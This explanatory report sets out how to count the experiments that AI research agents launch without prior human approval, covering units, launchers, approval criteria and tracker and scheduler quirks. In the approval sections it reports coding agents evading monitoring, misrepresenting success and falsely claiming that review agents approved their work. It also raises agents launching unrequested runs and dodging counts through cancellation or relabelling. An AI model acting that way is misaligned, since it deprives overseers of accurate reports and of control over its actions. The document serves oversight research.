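# Counting experiments launched by AI research agents without human sign-off

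## What the figure counts and why it is wanted

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it write code, submit computing jobs and read the results over many steps without a person prompting it at each one. The companies that build the largest AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use such agents in their own research. These agents can run experiments themselves, for example by training a model, testing it and starting again with different settings. The unapproved share is the number of experiments that agents launched without a person's prior approval, divided by the total number they launched.

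In a laboratory without agents, the researcher who wants an experiment usually types the command that starts it, so the question of sign-off rarely arises. With agents, one party wants the experiment and another starts it, often many times over. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported OpenAI's finding that by mid-October 2026 more than two-thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Someone running sixteen agents has little chance of reading every file they produce. Outsiders who want to know how closely people still supervise AI development have therefore begun to ask for numbers, and one would be the share of experiments launched without human approval. This share does not measure danger, because a trivial test may go unapproved while a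 riskier training run is approved.

### From a request to a result

In an invented example, a researcher asks an agent whether a small language model gets better at arithmetic when trained with a lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers. The agent reads the team's code and decides to test four learning rates three times each, using a different random starting point each time because one lucky start can mislead. For each of the twelve combinations, it writes a configuration file, a short text file that specifies the model, data, learning rate, number of training steps and hardware.

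A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program with one fixed configuration, so the agent has twelve training runs to do. These runs form a sweep, which is a set of runs launched together in which one or more settings vary.

A large laboratory shares a cluster of linked computers among many people and agents, and a program called the cluster scheduler queues their work and assigns it to machines. The agent submits a unit of work, called a job, and specifies the hardware it needs. The scheduler starts the job once enough processors are free. These processors are mostly GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and their use is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. If each training run occupies eight GPUs for six hours, it uses 48 GPU-hours, and the whole sweep uses 576.

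Each training run adjusts a model on data and saves the adjusted model to disk. The agent then launches twelve evaluations, one per model. An evaluation tests a model without training it. Each one uses one GPU for half an hour, so all twelve use six GPU-hours. The agent compares the scores and writes a summary for the researcher. It may also launch a thirteenth training run that nobody asked for, at a learning rate between the two best ones.

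A person could step in at six points along this path.

| Point | What exists by then | What a person could accept or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A sentence or two from the researcher | Looking into the question at all |
| Plan | Four learning rates, three starts each, about 576 GPU-hours | The design and size of the sweep |
| Configuration file | The exact settings of each run | Each run as it will execute |
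| Submission | A job in the scheduler's queue | The start of the job |
| Run | A program in progress on the GPUs | Its continuation |
| Result | Trained models, scores, the agent's summary | Reliance on the result, and any follow-up |

Only the request, the plan, the configuration file and the submission come before launch. A researcher who watches a run and stops it has controlled the run but has not approved its start. Approval is more informative at some of the early points than at others. The request is vague, since the researcher asked about learning rates and mentioned neither the twelve evaluations nor the thirteenth run. Approval is easiest to require at submission, because every job passes through the scheduler, but a person who sees only a job's name and the number of GPUs is approving the expense more than the experiment. A laboratory may not require approval at any of these points.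 If the agent has the same scheduler permissions as the researcher, everything after the request can happen without anyone checking it.

### The fraction

Written out, the figure is:

unapproved share = (agent-launched experiments without a qualifying human approval) ÷ (all agent-launched experiments)

The denominator is the number of experiments that agents launched. Counting them requires a definition of one experiment, which could be a job, a run or a whole sweep, and a way to tell whether an agent or a person launched it. The fraction excludes experiments that people launched. The numerator uses the same definitions but counts only experiments without human sign-off, so it also needs a rule for who can approve an experiment, how early they must do so, and whether one approval can cover many experiments, or even experiments that nobody has listed yet.

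In the arithmetic case, the figure depends heavily on these choices. Suppose the researcher read the sweep plan and approved it in writing, nobody looked at the evaluations, and the agent launched nothing more. Counted in runs, 12 of the agent's 24 experiments had no approval, or 50 per cent. Counted in GPU-hours, 6 of 582 had no approval, or about 1 per cent. If every run needs separate approval, none of the 24 counts as approved and the unapproved share is 100 per cent.

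Who launches an experiment matters just as much. If the researcher had started the sweep by hand from the agent's files, the twelve training runs would drop out of the fraction. Only the evaluations would remain, all of them unapproved, so the share would rise from 50 to 100 per cent, even though the same programs had run on the same machines and a person had been more involved. A company could also divide by all its experiments, including those that people launched. That gives a smaller number, which instead measures how much of the company's whole research programme goes ahead on an agent's initiative without approval.

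### Who has asked for figures of this kind

The fullest proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It sets out fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Much of its case rests on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automated researchers can widen the gap simply by working faster, since they produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour for people to review. Approval before launch is one form of control, and the share of experiments launched without it would show how often that control is missing.

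None of the fourteen metrics measures that share, but two come close. Metric 7 is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up training runs, dividing computing power between teams, and deployment. For each decision, the researchers involved would report what AI contributed, such as generating options, supplying analysis, drafting the memo, or making recommendations that people adopted without much change. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how it was overseen. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into existing approval workflows such as training-run sign-offs. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because a company must first define which decisions count as high-stakes, and they warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's part.

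A form attached to the sign-off is poorly suited to measuring the unapproved share, because an experiment that an agent starts on its own never generates a form. Metric 7 could show how much an AI system shaped decisions that people made, but it would miss most of the cases in which no person made a decision.

Metric 14 lists the actions that AI systems may take and the level of human review or approval, if any, that each requires. Examples include starting a training run, changing production code, deploying models and opening sensitive data. A company would report the default for each action and note significant deviations. Chan and colleagues call the metric's feasibility moderate to high. It is easier to produce than the survey because any company that gives agents access to its systems has already had to decide what they may do.

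However, a permission list only states a policy, while a count records what agents did. Suppose that a company lets agents launch any job below 50 GPU-hours without approval and requires a person's approval above that line. In March its agents launch 900 small jobs and 100 large ones. If everyone follows the policy, 90 per cent of the launches are unapproved. In April the agents launch 200 small jobs and 300 large ones, and the share falls to 40 per cent, although the list has not changed. The list also shows little about how agents divide up their work. The twelve training runs in the arithmetic case, submitted as separate jobs of 48 GPU-hours each, would all fall below the line, though the sweep uses 576 GPU-hours in total.

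Practice can also depart from policy. Chan and colleagues note that a company may grant exceptions freely and that human approval may be perfunctory. A count includes the exceptions if the records show them. It includes launches with perfunctory approval only if they count as unapproved under the approval rule, which is hard to determine from records alone. The list is still needed to interpret the count. If 40 per cent of launches had no approval, the agents may have stayed within their permissions, or they may have started large jobs that someone should have approved.

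Two other metrics in the same paper would help produce the figure. Metric 12, on how a company distributes its computing power, includes the idea of a classifier that tags the jobs submitted to a cluster, and a tag for agent-launched jobs would provide much of what the denominator requires. Metric 9 would record whether each output in a random sample of AI outputs had human review, and of what kind. This resembles the unapproved share, but it covers outputs such as code changes and data analyses, and its purpose is to find out how many have defects.

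A workshop in July 2025 led to similar requests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *When AI Builds AI*. They suggest tracking how often humans review various tasks or intervene in them, as one way to gauge the size and sophistication of the work that companies delegate to AI. They mark the group of indicators that includes this one as especially valuable, but not as one of the easiest to collect now. They also suggest comparing the computing power used for mainly human-designed experiments with that used for mainly AI-designed ones, which could indicate how far a company's leadership trusts the agents' judgement about what is worth trying.

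Neither indicator would reveal the share of experiments launched without approval. Review and intervention can happen after an experiment has finished, so they don't show that anyone approved its launch. Knowing who designed an experiment doesn't show this either. A person may check an AI-designed sweep line by line before approving it, and an agent may rerun, unasked, an experiment that a researcher designed last year. A company could therefore report that people designed nearly all its experiments and still have a high unapproved share.

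Both requests reappear in a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The report followed an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. It builds on CSET's findings, and its first recommendation is that companies publish, among other things, how often humans review or intervene in each type of task and the ratio of computing power between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. Its sixth is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, write guidelines that include required levels of human oversight during automated research. The sixth recommendation gives the unapproved share a more definite use, because if a guideline required human approval for every training run above a certain size, somebody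 would have to count the runs above that size that went ahead without it.

### Disclosure, and whether anyone has published the share

IFP thinks companies should share such numbers publicly as a matter of industry norms, not because the law requires it. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model is meant to behave. Opinions at the CSET workshop ranged more widely, and some participants with government experience spoke well of the companies' willingness to share information informally with government agencies. Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal requirements could make companies more careful about what they share, for example by giving legal teams more say, and could make it harder to change what companies report as understanding improves. They also describe a possible compromise in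 which the government receives detailed information and the public a more general account. OpenAI goes further than IFP, arguing in the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but IFP points out that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. The public therefore depends on what companies volunteer. Toner and colleagues call this information patchy, for reasons that apply fairly strongly here. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it, the details may be commercially sensitive, and a company may prefer to release the numbers that suit it.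 Measuring the share of experiments launched without approval would also take real work, because approvals and job records may be stored in different systems.

As of December 2026, no company, government or institute appears to have published the unapproved share or a definition of it. The nearest published figures measure other things. OpenAI's figure of 35 per cent for launching training runs estimates how often agents succeed at that task on their own, and an agent can succeed with or without permission. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is the share of its AI research work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that people give high-level instructions and supervise while the model does most of the work (reported by 杨 in September in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*).

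It is not quite certain that no company has published such a figure. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google has also released data on how its staff use AI, and a similar figure could appear under another name in a company's technical appendix. A company may also keep the count internally, since anyone with access to both the scheduler's records and the approvals could attempt it.

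## Deciding what is one experiment and who launched it

A laboratory's records rarely include a list of experiments. The cluster scheduler lists jobs, and the experiment tracker, a program in which researchers store the settings and results of their work, lists runs. A researcher testing a single idea may create hundreds of entries in each.

### How common tools use the words

MLflow, an open-source tracker, defines an experiment as a named group of runs, and a run as a single execution of model training, such as one execution of a script called train.py. An experiment can hold one run or several thousand. In MLflow's pages on generative AI, one experiment stands for an entire application, such as a chatbot, together with its datasets and evaluation runs. A company that counted MLflow experiments could therefore report a small and steady number however many programs its agents launched.

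Weights & Biases, a competing tracker, uses "run" and "experiment" almost the other way round. Its reference page *class wandb.Run* defines a run as a unit of computation that is typically one experiment. However, Weights & Biases' *Overview* lists downloading a colleague's dataset among the common uses of a run, so a raw count can include entries that neither trained nor tested a model. The count also depends on how a team logs training that is spread over many cooperating processes. The team can log one run per process or one run for all of them, so the same program on 64 processes appears as 64 runs or as one.

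The tools also differ in how they handle sweeps. Weights & Biases gives each sweep an identifier and attaches it to the sweep's runs. A sweep need not have a fixed size. Weights & Biases explains that a search that picks settings at random, or by a statistical model of earlier results, continues until someone stops it. The user starts a "sweep agent" to execute the runs. This is an ordinary worker program, not an AI agent, but searching the logs for "agent" would find both.

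MLflow records a sweep as a parent run with child runs, and in its example the parent only groups the children and holds no results. Databricks, a data platform with automatic MLflow logging, creates a main run plus one child run for each setting it tests, so a test of ten settings can produce eleven runs. Trackio, a tracker from the AI company Hugging Face, has no sweep feature. In Hugging Face's *Hyperparameter Sweeps*, a sweep is a plain Python loop whose runs share a group label, and the user can write the search or ask a coding agent to write it.

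Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, has no term for an experiment or a sweep. Its closest equivalent, described in *Job Array Support*, is the job array, a collection of similar jobs, called tasks, that a user submits with one command. Slurm creates a single record for the whole array and adds more mainly as tasks start. In one example from the documentation, a single line of the queue represents 1,020 waiting tasks. A started task has its own job number and behaves like any other job, but it also keeps the array's number. A count of records may therefore rise from one while the array is waiting to a thousand a day later.

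### One sweep, counted from the launch to the last job

Suppose an agent wants to find good settings for a model and has 81 candidate configurations. Training all 81 to the end would take a lot of compute, so it uses successive halving, a method that trains many configurations briefly, discards the weak ones and trains the survivors for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a schedule that keeps the best third at each stage, with training measured in epochs, or full passes over the training data. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) teaches the method with the same 81 candidates. The agent starts the whole search with one command. Each stage trains its configurations from scratch as separate jobs, and a further job tests each resulting model on each of four benchmarks.

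| Stage | Configurations | Epochs for each | Training jobs | Evaluation jobs | Epochs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 324 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 108 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 12 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 4 | 81 |
| Whole sweep | 81 different | | 121 | 484 | 405 |

The agent has made 1 launch, tried 81 configurations and started 605 jobs, of which 121 were for training and 484 for evaluation. Any of these numbers is a correct count of what it launched, but they give different weight to different parts of the sweep. Evaluations make up 80 per cent of the jobs, though each probably uses little computing. The first stage accounts for two-thirds of the jobs but only a fifth of the training.

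The count also depends on the logging tool and how it is set up. Weights & Biases has an early-stopping feature that ends weak runs at preset points. A sweep of these configurations with that feature would log 81 training runs. If the agent logged every training job in MLflow under one parent run, it would log 122. inspect-wandb's *Concepts* describes a link between Weights & Biases and Inspect, a program for testing language models. The link records a whole set of evaluations as a single run, so if the four benchmarks were in one set, 484 evaluations would appear as 121 runs.

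In Slurm, the agent could submit each stage as an array, for five arrays in total, or put everything inside one job, since a single job can hold many runs. For example, the *Weights & Biases* guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute includes a Slurm script that starts the tracker's worker programs.

The plan is also an unreliable source for the count. In this example, the full Hyperband method runs successive halving five times, each with a different number of starting configurations. The table that Li and colleagues print for it starts with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 configurations, for a total of 128, but the formula in their algorithm gives 81, 34, 15, 8 and 5, for a total of 143. Approving "one Hyperband search" therefore doesn't settle how many configurations it will try, so the count has to come from what the agent launched.

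### Choosing a unit

The job is the easiest unit to count. Every program on the shared cluster passes through the scheduler, whether or not anyone connected it to a tracker, and Slurm's *sacct* command lists each job and the steps inside it. But the number of jobs depends on how users divide their work. The University of Luxembourg's computing service, UL HPC, keeps Slurm's default limit of 1,001 on the size of a job array and suggests that users who reach it consider GNU parallel, a program that can run many commands inside one job. A user who takes this advice may turn two thousand jobs into one without changing the research. Jobs that copy files or prepare data inflate the total. The total can also be too low because job IDs may repeat after a reset, according to Ubuntu's copy of the accounting manual, and only the submission time then distinguishes two jobs with the same ID.

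The run is closer to what a program did. It separates two tests that share a job, and a count of runs rises when agents do more work. But it gives great weight to sweeps, so an agent that always repeats each test with ten random starting points appears ten times as active as one that runs each test once. Trackers record runs, with the differences already described, but only if the program tells the tracker to start one. A script that an agent wrote in a hurry may never do so, and then the scheduler's record is the only trace.

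Counting configurations leaves out repeats and stages, so it is a good measure of how many different designs the agent tried. But someone must decide which settings make two configurations different. Four learning rates with three random starts each make four configurations if the random start doesn't matter and twelve if it does. The same settings can also produce a different experiment after the code changes. Trackers usually store the settings, but a script has to compare them and ignore fields such as the name of the output folder.

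A launch group contains all the runs that result from one launch decision. A launch decision is a choice to start some specified work, including any later runs that follow from fixed rules in that work. The 605 jobs of the successive-halving sweep form one group because the command that started them already contained the rule for choosing survivors. The arithmetic case has three groups because the agent launched twelve training runs, then decided to launch the evaluations, and then decided to launch a thirteenth training run after seeing the results.

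This unit fits the question of approval best, since a person can accept or refuse a decision when it is made. Its drawback is that a ten-minute test and a month of training on thousands of GPUs each count as one. If an agent submitted the 81 configurations one by one under a single plan, they should still form one group. Otherwise, the count would depend on how many commands the agent used.

Whether a run starts a new group depends on what chose it. Runs chosen by a conventional search program that picks settings by a formula stay in the same group, even if the program runs for weeks. If a language model reads the results and picks the next settings, every pick is a new launch decision, because nobody who inspected the program beforehand could have worked out what it would try. This also applies when the agent puts the model inside a loop and starts the loop only once.

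Array numbers, sweep identifiers, group labels and parent runs in the logs each capture only some launch groups. The five stages of the example could have five different array numbers, and a team may use the same group label for months. It is more reliable to have the tool agents use to submit work attach one identifier to everything a decision sets off.

Of the possible units, the research question is closest to the everyday meaning of an experiment. "Does a lower learning rate improve arithmetic?" is one question, however many runs it takes. Counting questions would help show who sets the direction of research. It is a poor basis for the unapproved share, though, because two careful people would divide a month of work into different numbers of questions, and a single question can cover many decisions to use computing power. No log reliably records research questions. An MLflow experiment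 comes closest, when a team creates one for each question.

For these reasons, the launch group should be the main unit, with the number of runs reported alongside it. The choice of unit can greatly change the unapproved share, and it affects OpenAI's count of experiments per experimenter in the same way.

### Rules for the hard cases

A rule for awkward cases should keep the count from changing for reasons unrelated to anyone's decision to experiment. It should also rely more on recorded facts, such as settings, start times and GPU-hours, than on labels the agent chose. The following rules apply to both units.

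| Case | Count of runs | Count of launch groups |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, then restart with the same settings | Same run | Same group |
| Resumption from a saved model, nothing changed | Same run | Same group |
| Resumption with changed settings, or past the planned length | New run | New group, unless the original launch included the change |
| Debugging run above a published size limit | Counts | Counts |
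| Debugging run below that limit | Left out, with the number reported | Left out, with the number reported |
| Evaluation that fires automatically during training | New run if it is a separate program | Same group as the training |
| Run that the agent cancels after it starts | Counts | Counts |
| Run that the agent cancels in the queue | Left out | Counts only if another run in the group started |
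| Model queries that only generate data | Left out, with GPU-hours reported | Left out, with GPU-hours reported |

A restart after a crash should not count as a new experiment, because it repeats one that someone has already chosen. Counting restarts would make faulty hardware look like agent activity. Trackers already support this rule. For example, Weights & Biases lets a crashed run resume under its old identifier, and it can put a sweep run back in the queue when the cluster takes the machine away for other work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of the tasks that make up AI research, likewise treats restoring a run to health as part of monitoring it. But agents often repair a crash by changing something, such as lowering the learning rate after training became unstable. If the change could affect the result, the repaired version is a new run and also a new group,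 because the agent chose the change after the launch.

Training programs regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, from which they can continue later. Two experiment trackers, Weights & Biases (with its *Fork a run* function) and Neptune (with *Fork an experiment*), create a new run when a user goes back to an earlier step to try other settings. But Weights & Biases also has a function for rewinding a run, which keeps the old identifier even though the user can record a different history from that point and add new settings. Anyone counting experiments should therefore compare the settings themselves.

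If later stages of the successive-halving sweep continued from saved models instead of starting afresh, the 121 jobs would make up only 81 training runs, and total training would fall from 405 epochs to 297. Training the surviving configurations for longer would not create new runs, since the agent set those lengths at launch.

Debugging runs are harder to classify. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and placed debugging under the design of experiments, separately from running them. On this view, a two-minute run to see whether the code works is a step in preparing an experiment. An agent may do twenty of these before one real sweep, so in a count of launch groups the tests would outnumber the sweep twenty to one. Leaving out whatever the agent calls debugging would be worse, because an agent or a company could then remove any experiment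 from the count by renaming it. A size limit is harder to abuse. A company might leave out any launch group that uses less than one GPU-hour, provided that it sets the limit beforehand and reports how many groups fell under it. The limit has to apply to the whole group. In the arithmetic case, each evaluation used only half a GPU-hour, but the twelve together used six, so they stay in the count.

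Many training programs test the model at regular intervals. The person or agent who launched the training chose that schedule, so these tests belong to the training's launch group. A test counts as its own run if it starts as a separate program, and otherwise it is part of the training run. Without the distinction between runs and launch groups, a team that moved its tests into separate jobs would seem to have done many more experiments. An agent that looks at a finished model and decides to test it on something else has made a new launch decision.

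An agent that cancels a run after ten minutes has still launched it. Leaving out cancelled runs would be a serious gap, since an agent could start a run without permission, take what it needed from the first results and stop. It is better to count a run when it starts on a machine than when it is submitted, because a job that never left the queue used no GPUs and produced nothing. Weights & Biases marks runs as finished, failed, crashed or killed, and runs in all four states had started. Slurm's *Job State Codes* has one label for every job that a user or an administrator cancelled, whether or not the job had started, so whoever is counting must also check for a start time.

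Querying an existing model only to collect its answers, for example as training data for another model, does not count as a run, because it neither trains nor tests a model. Every step an AI research agent takes is also a query to a model, so a count of queries would consist largely of the agents' own reasoning. If someone scores the answers to find out how good the model is, the work is an evaluation and counts. When a training method has the model generate text and then learn from it, the generation is part of the training run. Large-scale data generation can occupy many GPUs, so its GPU-hours should appear separately. The job type in Weights & Biases, which can mark a run as training, evaluation or inference, is a starting point for sorting these cases, but whoever fills it in can get it wrong.

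### Who launched it

Under the proposed test, an AI agent launched an experiment if the agent took the last deliberate step that started it. A deliberate step is a choice to start particular work, or to set up something that will start it later. A scheduler assigning a job to a machine doesn't count as a deliberate step, and neither does an automatic restart, so an automatically restarted run keeps its original launcher.

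| Situation | Agent-launched? |
|---|---|
| A person submits a configuration that an agent wrote | No, but report the number |
| An agent submits a job during a live session with a person | Yes |
| An agent submits a job while working in the background | Yes |
| A subagent, which another agent started, submits a job | Yes |
| A scheduled or event-triggered pipeline that an agent set up starts a job | Yes |

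When a person submits the agent's configuration, the agent may have done nearly all the intellectual work, but the person still had to act before anything happened and could have declined. Counting these cases as agent-launched would measure who writes experiments instead of who starts them. Writing experiments is closer to what Anthropic means by work that Claude "leads". Epoch AI rates research tasks from 0 to 5 by how much of the work AI does. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves the output. A task can earn that rating whether the researcher or the agent submitted the job, so such ratings can't replace a record of launches.

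When an agent submits a job during a live session, the launch counts as the agent's, even though the researcher is exchanging messages with it and might have interrupted. Being able to interrupt is different from launching, and a researcher with four agents may be watching only one. If the software shows the command and waits for the researcher to click "yes", the agent still submits the job. The click is evidence about approval, which affects the numerator.

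This is the weakest point of the test, because approving an agent's launch with a click may take the same amount of human thought as submitting an agent-written configuration by hand. Only the approved launch counts in the denominator, so a company could change its published share by switching from one method to the other. If it also reports how many agent-written configurations people submitted, readers can add them back to the denominator.

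Background agents are the clearest case, because a person gives the agent a task and it works alone, perhaps overnight. Using subagents doesn't change who launched the experiment, since no person has stepped in, but it can change the number of groups. If an agent divides one fixed sweep among ten subagents, the sweep is still one group. If it gives each subagent a goal and lets it choose its own runs, each decision to launch starts a new group. Starting a subagent does not count as an experiment.

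An agent might set up a pipeline that tests every new checkpoint in a folder or retrains a small model every night, and the jobs may run weeks after the agent has finished its work. These jobs are agent-launched, even if a person owns the account that runs them, because the agent made the last choice. Every run counts as a run, but a nightly pipeline should count as one launch group in each reporting period. Counting one group per night would mostly measure the number of nights in the period, and counting one group for the pipeline's whole life would leave it out of every period after the first.

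A pipeline that a person set up is person-launched, even if its jobs run at night with nobody present. It becomes agent-launched if the pipeline starts an AI agent that then chooses the experiments, or if an agent later changes what the pipeline runs and no person puts the change into effect.

Existing logs aren't enough to answer these questions. MLflow stores the name of the file that launched a run, and Weights & Biases stores the user or team the run belongs to. Slurm's queue shows a user name. If an agent uses a researcher's account, its jobs look like the researcher's own. A laboratory that wants to count agents' experiments therefore has to give agents separate accounts, or mark their jobs at submission, before the counting period begins.

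The test for who launched an experiment must appear next to the figure, because it decides which experiments enter the fraction. Suppose a laboratory has 100 launch groups in a month. People wrote and submitted 20 themselves, and submitted another 20 that agents had written. Agents launched 30 in live sessions and 25 in the background, and pipelines that agents had set up launched 5. Of these groups, 24 had no approval of any kind, all of them launched by background agents or pipelines. Under the test used here, agents launched 60 groups, and the unapproved share is 40 per cent. A company that counted only background agents and pipelines would have a denominator of 30 and a share of 80 per cent. A company that used the test here but added the 20 groups that agents wrote and people submitted would have a denominator of 80 and a share of 30 per cent.

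## Deciding what counts as human approval

Of the 60 launch groups that agents started in the last example, 24 had no approval. Suppose the other 36 each had something a company might call approval. In 23 cases, a researcher in a live session clicked "yes" on a prompt, though 8 of those prompts showed only the name of a script. Four groups launched under a setting that accepts every action automatically, and three launched on the basis of the researcher's opening request. The remaining six came from background agents. A researcher reviewed three of them the next morning, two started because nobody objected within a time limit, and a second AI approved one. The unapproved share is 40 per cent if all 36 count as approved and 100 per cent if none do.

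### The parts of a sign-off

The clearest case of human approval is a specific approval, in which a person says yes to one described experiment. Someone classifying launches from the records can check five conditions: the person had the authority to approve the experiment, answered before the launch, had seen what would run, could have refused, and left a record.

An approver has authority if the laboratory had already given them the power to accept or refuse experiments of that kind and size. A clerk can check this only against a dated list of approvers, which may not be public. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis of public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, carried out by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. The researchers found no named person or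 team for several controls, including the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Somebody inside each company may well hold that power, but an outside checker wouldn't know who.

Approval must come before the first run starts on a machine, so approval given while the job is still queued is in time. If some runs of a sweep start before approval, the whole launch group counts as unapproved, but the count of unapproved runs includes only those early runs.

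The approver must also have seen what would run. A usable description gives the model, the data, the settings that vary, the number of runs and the most GPU-hours the group may use. A script should produce it from the configuration files, because an agent's own account can mislead. Help Net Security reports that reviewers tend to go along with an agent's stated intent when it hands over code with an explanation of what it did and why. A clerk can establish what was on the approver's screen, but not whether the approver read it.

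A person has a real chance to refuse only if the system holds the launch until they answer, so that a no would stop it. A message announcing that a job will start regardless doesn't give anyone that chance. An engineer ordered to accept everything doesn't have it either, although the records will rarely contain such orders.

Finally, the approval must be recorded when it is given, somewhere the agent cannot write, with the approver's name, the time and the description. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. In some of these cases, agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, so an "approved" entry in an agent's own log is weak evidence.

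If approval counts only when it is recorded, the share of unapproved experiments will be too high in a laboratory that settles things in conversation. A researcher who reads a plan and agrees to it aloud has exercised real control, yet the experiment counts as unapproved. The laboratory can correct this by writing its approvals down, whereas nobody could check a count that relied on people's memories.

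### Borderline cases

| Case | Part that fails | Specific approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request, such as "find out whether this works" | Nobody saw what would run | No, unless the request itself describes the runs |
| Click on a permission prompt | Often, the person did not see what would run | Only if the prompt displayed the description |
| Automatic-accept setting | Nobody saw what would run or could refuse it | No |
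| Silence after a time limit | Nobody gave a yes, so no record of one exists | No |
| Review after the run | The answer came too late | No |
| Approval by another AI | No person gave it | No |
| Approval by the person who prompted the agent | None, if that person has authority | Yes |

An opening request usually comes from someone with authority, before the launch, and the chat log preserves it, but it contains no experiment to approve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions (what to do) while Claude makes most of the execution decisions (how to do it). In the arithmetic case, the agent chose the whole sweep to answer the researcher's question.

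Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similarly narrow reading of requests in its rules for an automated checker of Claude's actions. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction.

Likewise, a request for experiments counts as approval if a clerk can list the planned runs from the request alone. "Train this model at these four learning rates, three starts each, then stop" would qualify if it also limited the GPU-hours. Even then, the thirteenth run in the arithmetic case would be unapproved.

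Turning on an automatic-accept setting is a human decision, and the software may record when the person made it. But they made it before the experiment existed, so they could not review or refuse that experiment. At most, the setting is blanket approval for a class of future experiments that nobody has listed, and it should not count as approval of a specific one.

Under approval by silence, an agent posts its plan and starts after, say, four hours unless somebody objects. People can veto the plan if they are awake and reading their messages, but the records look the same whether an approver read the plan and was content or was asleep the whole time. If the approver writes "fine" before the time runs out, the clerk records a specific approval. Otherwise the clerk counts the group as unapproved, and the laboratory can report separately how many plans started without a reply and how many drew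 an objection.

Review after a run does not count as approval of that run, though it is common practice and can still catch a bad result before anyone relies on it. According to Help Net Security, as of June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic monitored their internal coding agents after the fact. OpenAI used a reasoning model to cover about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, and people at Anthropic reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week. A researcher who reads last night's results and writes "good, carry on" has approved the next experiment, if the message describes it, but not the one that has already run. The clerk should use the time the system saved the approval, because a person can type any date into a form.

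Approval from a second AI does not count as human approval, even if the AI reads the configuration file more thoroughly than a busy researcher would. The two are easy to confuse when agents start other agents. Anthropic points out that a subagent receives the instruction from the agent that started it in place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. A clerk who finds an approval from "the user" therefore has to trace it back to a person's account.

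Researchers will probably approve many of their own agents' experiments, so the share launched without human sign-off may depend greatly on whether those approvals count. Counting them means accepting approval from someone who wants the result and offers no second opinion, but the same researcher, working without an agent, would have launched the experiment without asking anyone. If the rule required a second person only for agents' experiments, the share would measure independent review instead of human sign-off.

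An approval by the researcher who prompted the agent should count when the list of approvers gives that researcher authority over launches of that size. For example, if the laboratory requires a second person to approve launches above 1,000 GPU-hours, the researcher has no authority above that limit, so the approval doesn't count. The laboratory can also report how many approvals came from somebody other than the person who prompted the agent.

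### Clicks on permission prompts

A click has most of the parts of a sign-off, since the person is present and the agent waits and stops if they refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's standard settings long required a click before every file change and every command. The usual weakness is that the person saw too little of what they approved. For example, a prompt asking to run *sbatch sweep.sh*, which submits a script to Slurm, shows neither the learning rates nor the number of runs.

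Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Neither rate proves that people approve prompts without reading them, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful person would accept too.

In an experiment described in the later post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.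 Fatigue can explain the decline, but testers let most of the dangerous commands through even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a researcher whose team pays for the GPUs. A destructive command also differs from an unwanted experiment, which may only waste computing power. And Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether a click shows that somebody considered the command.

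People are more demanding when they see a whole piece of work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they wanted a different design, but that is a good reason to refuse an experiment. For cluster launches, this favours asking for approval of the sweep plan rather than of each command.

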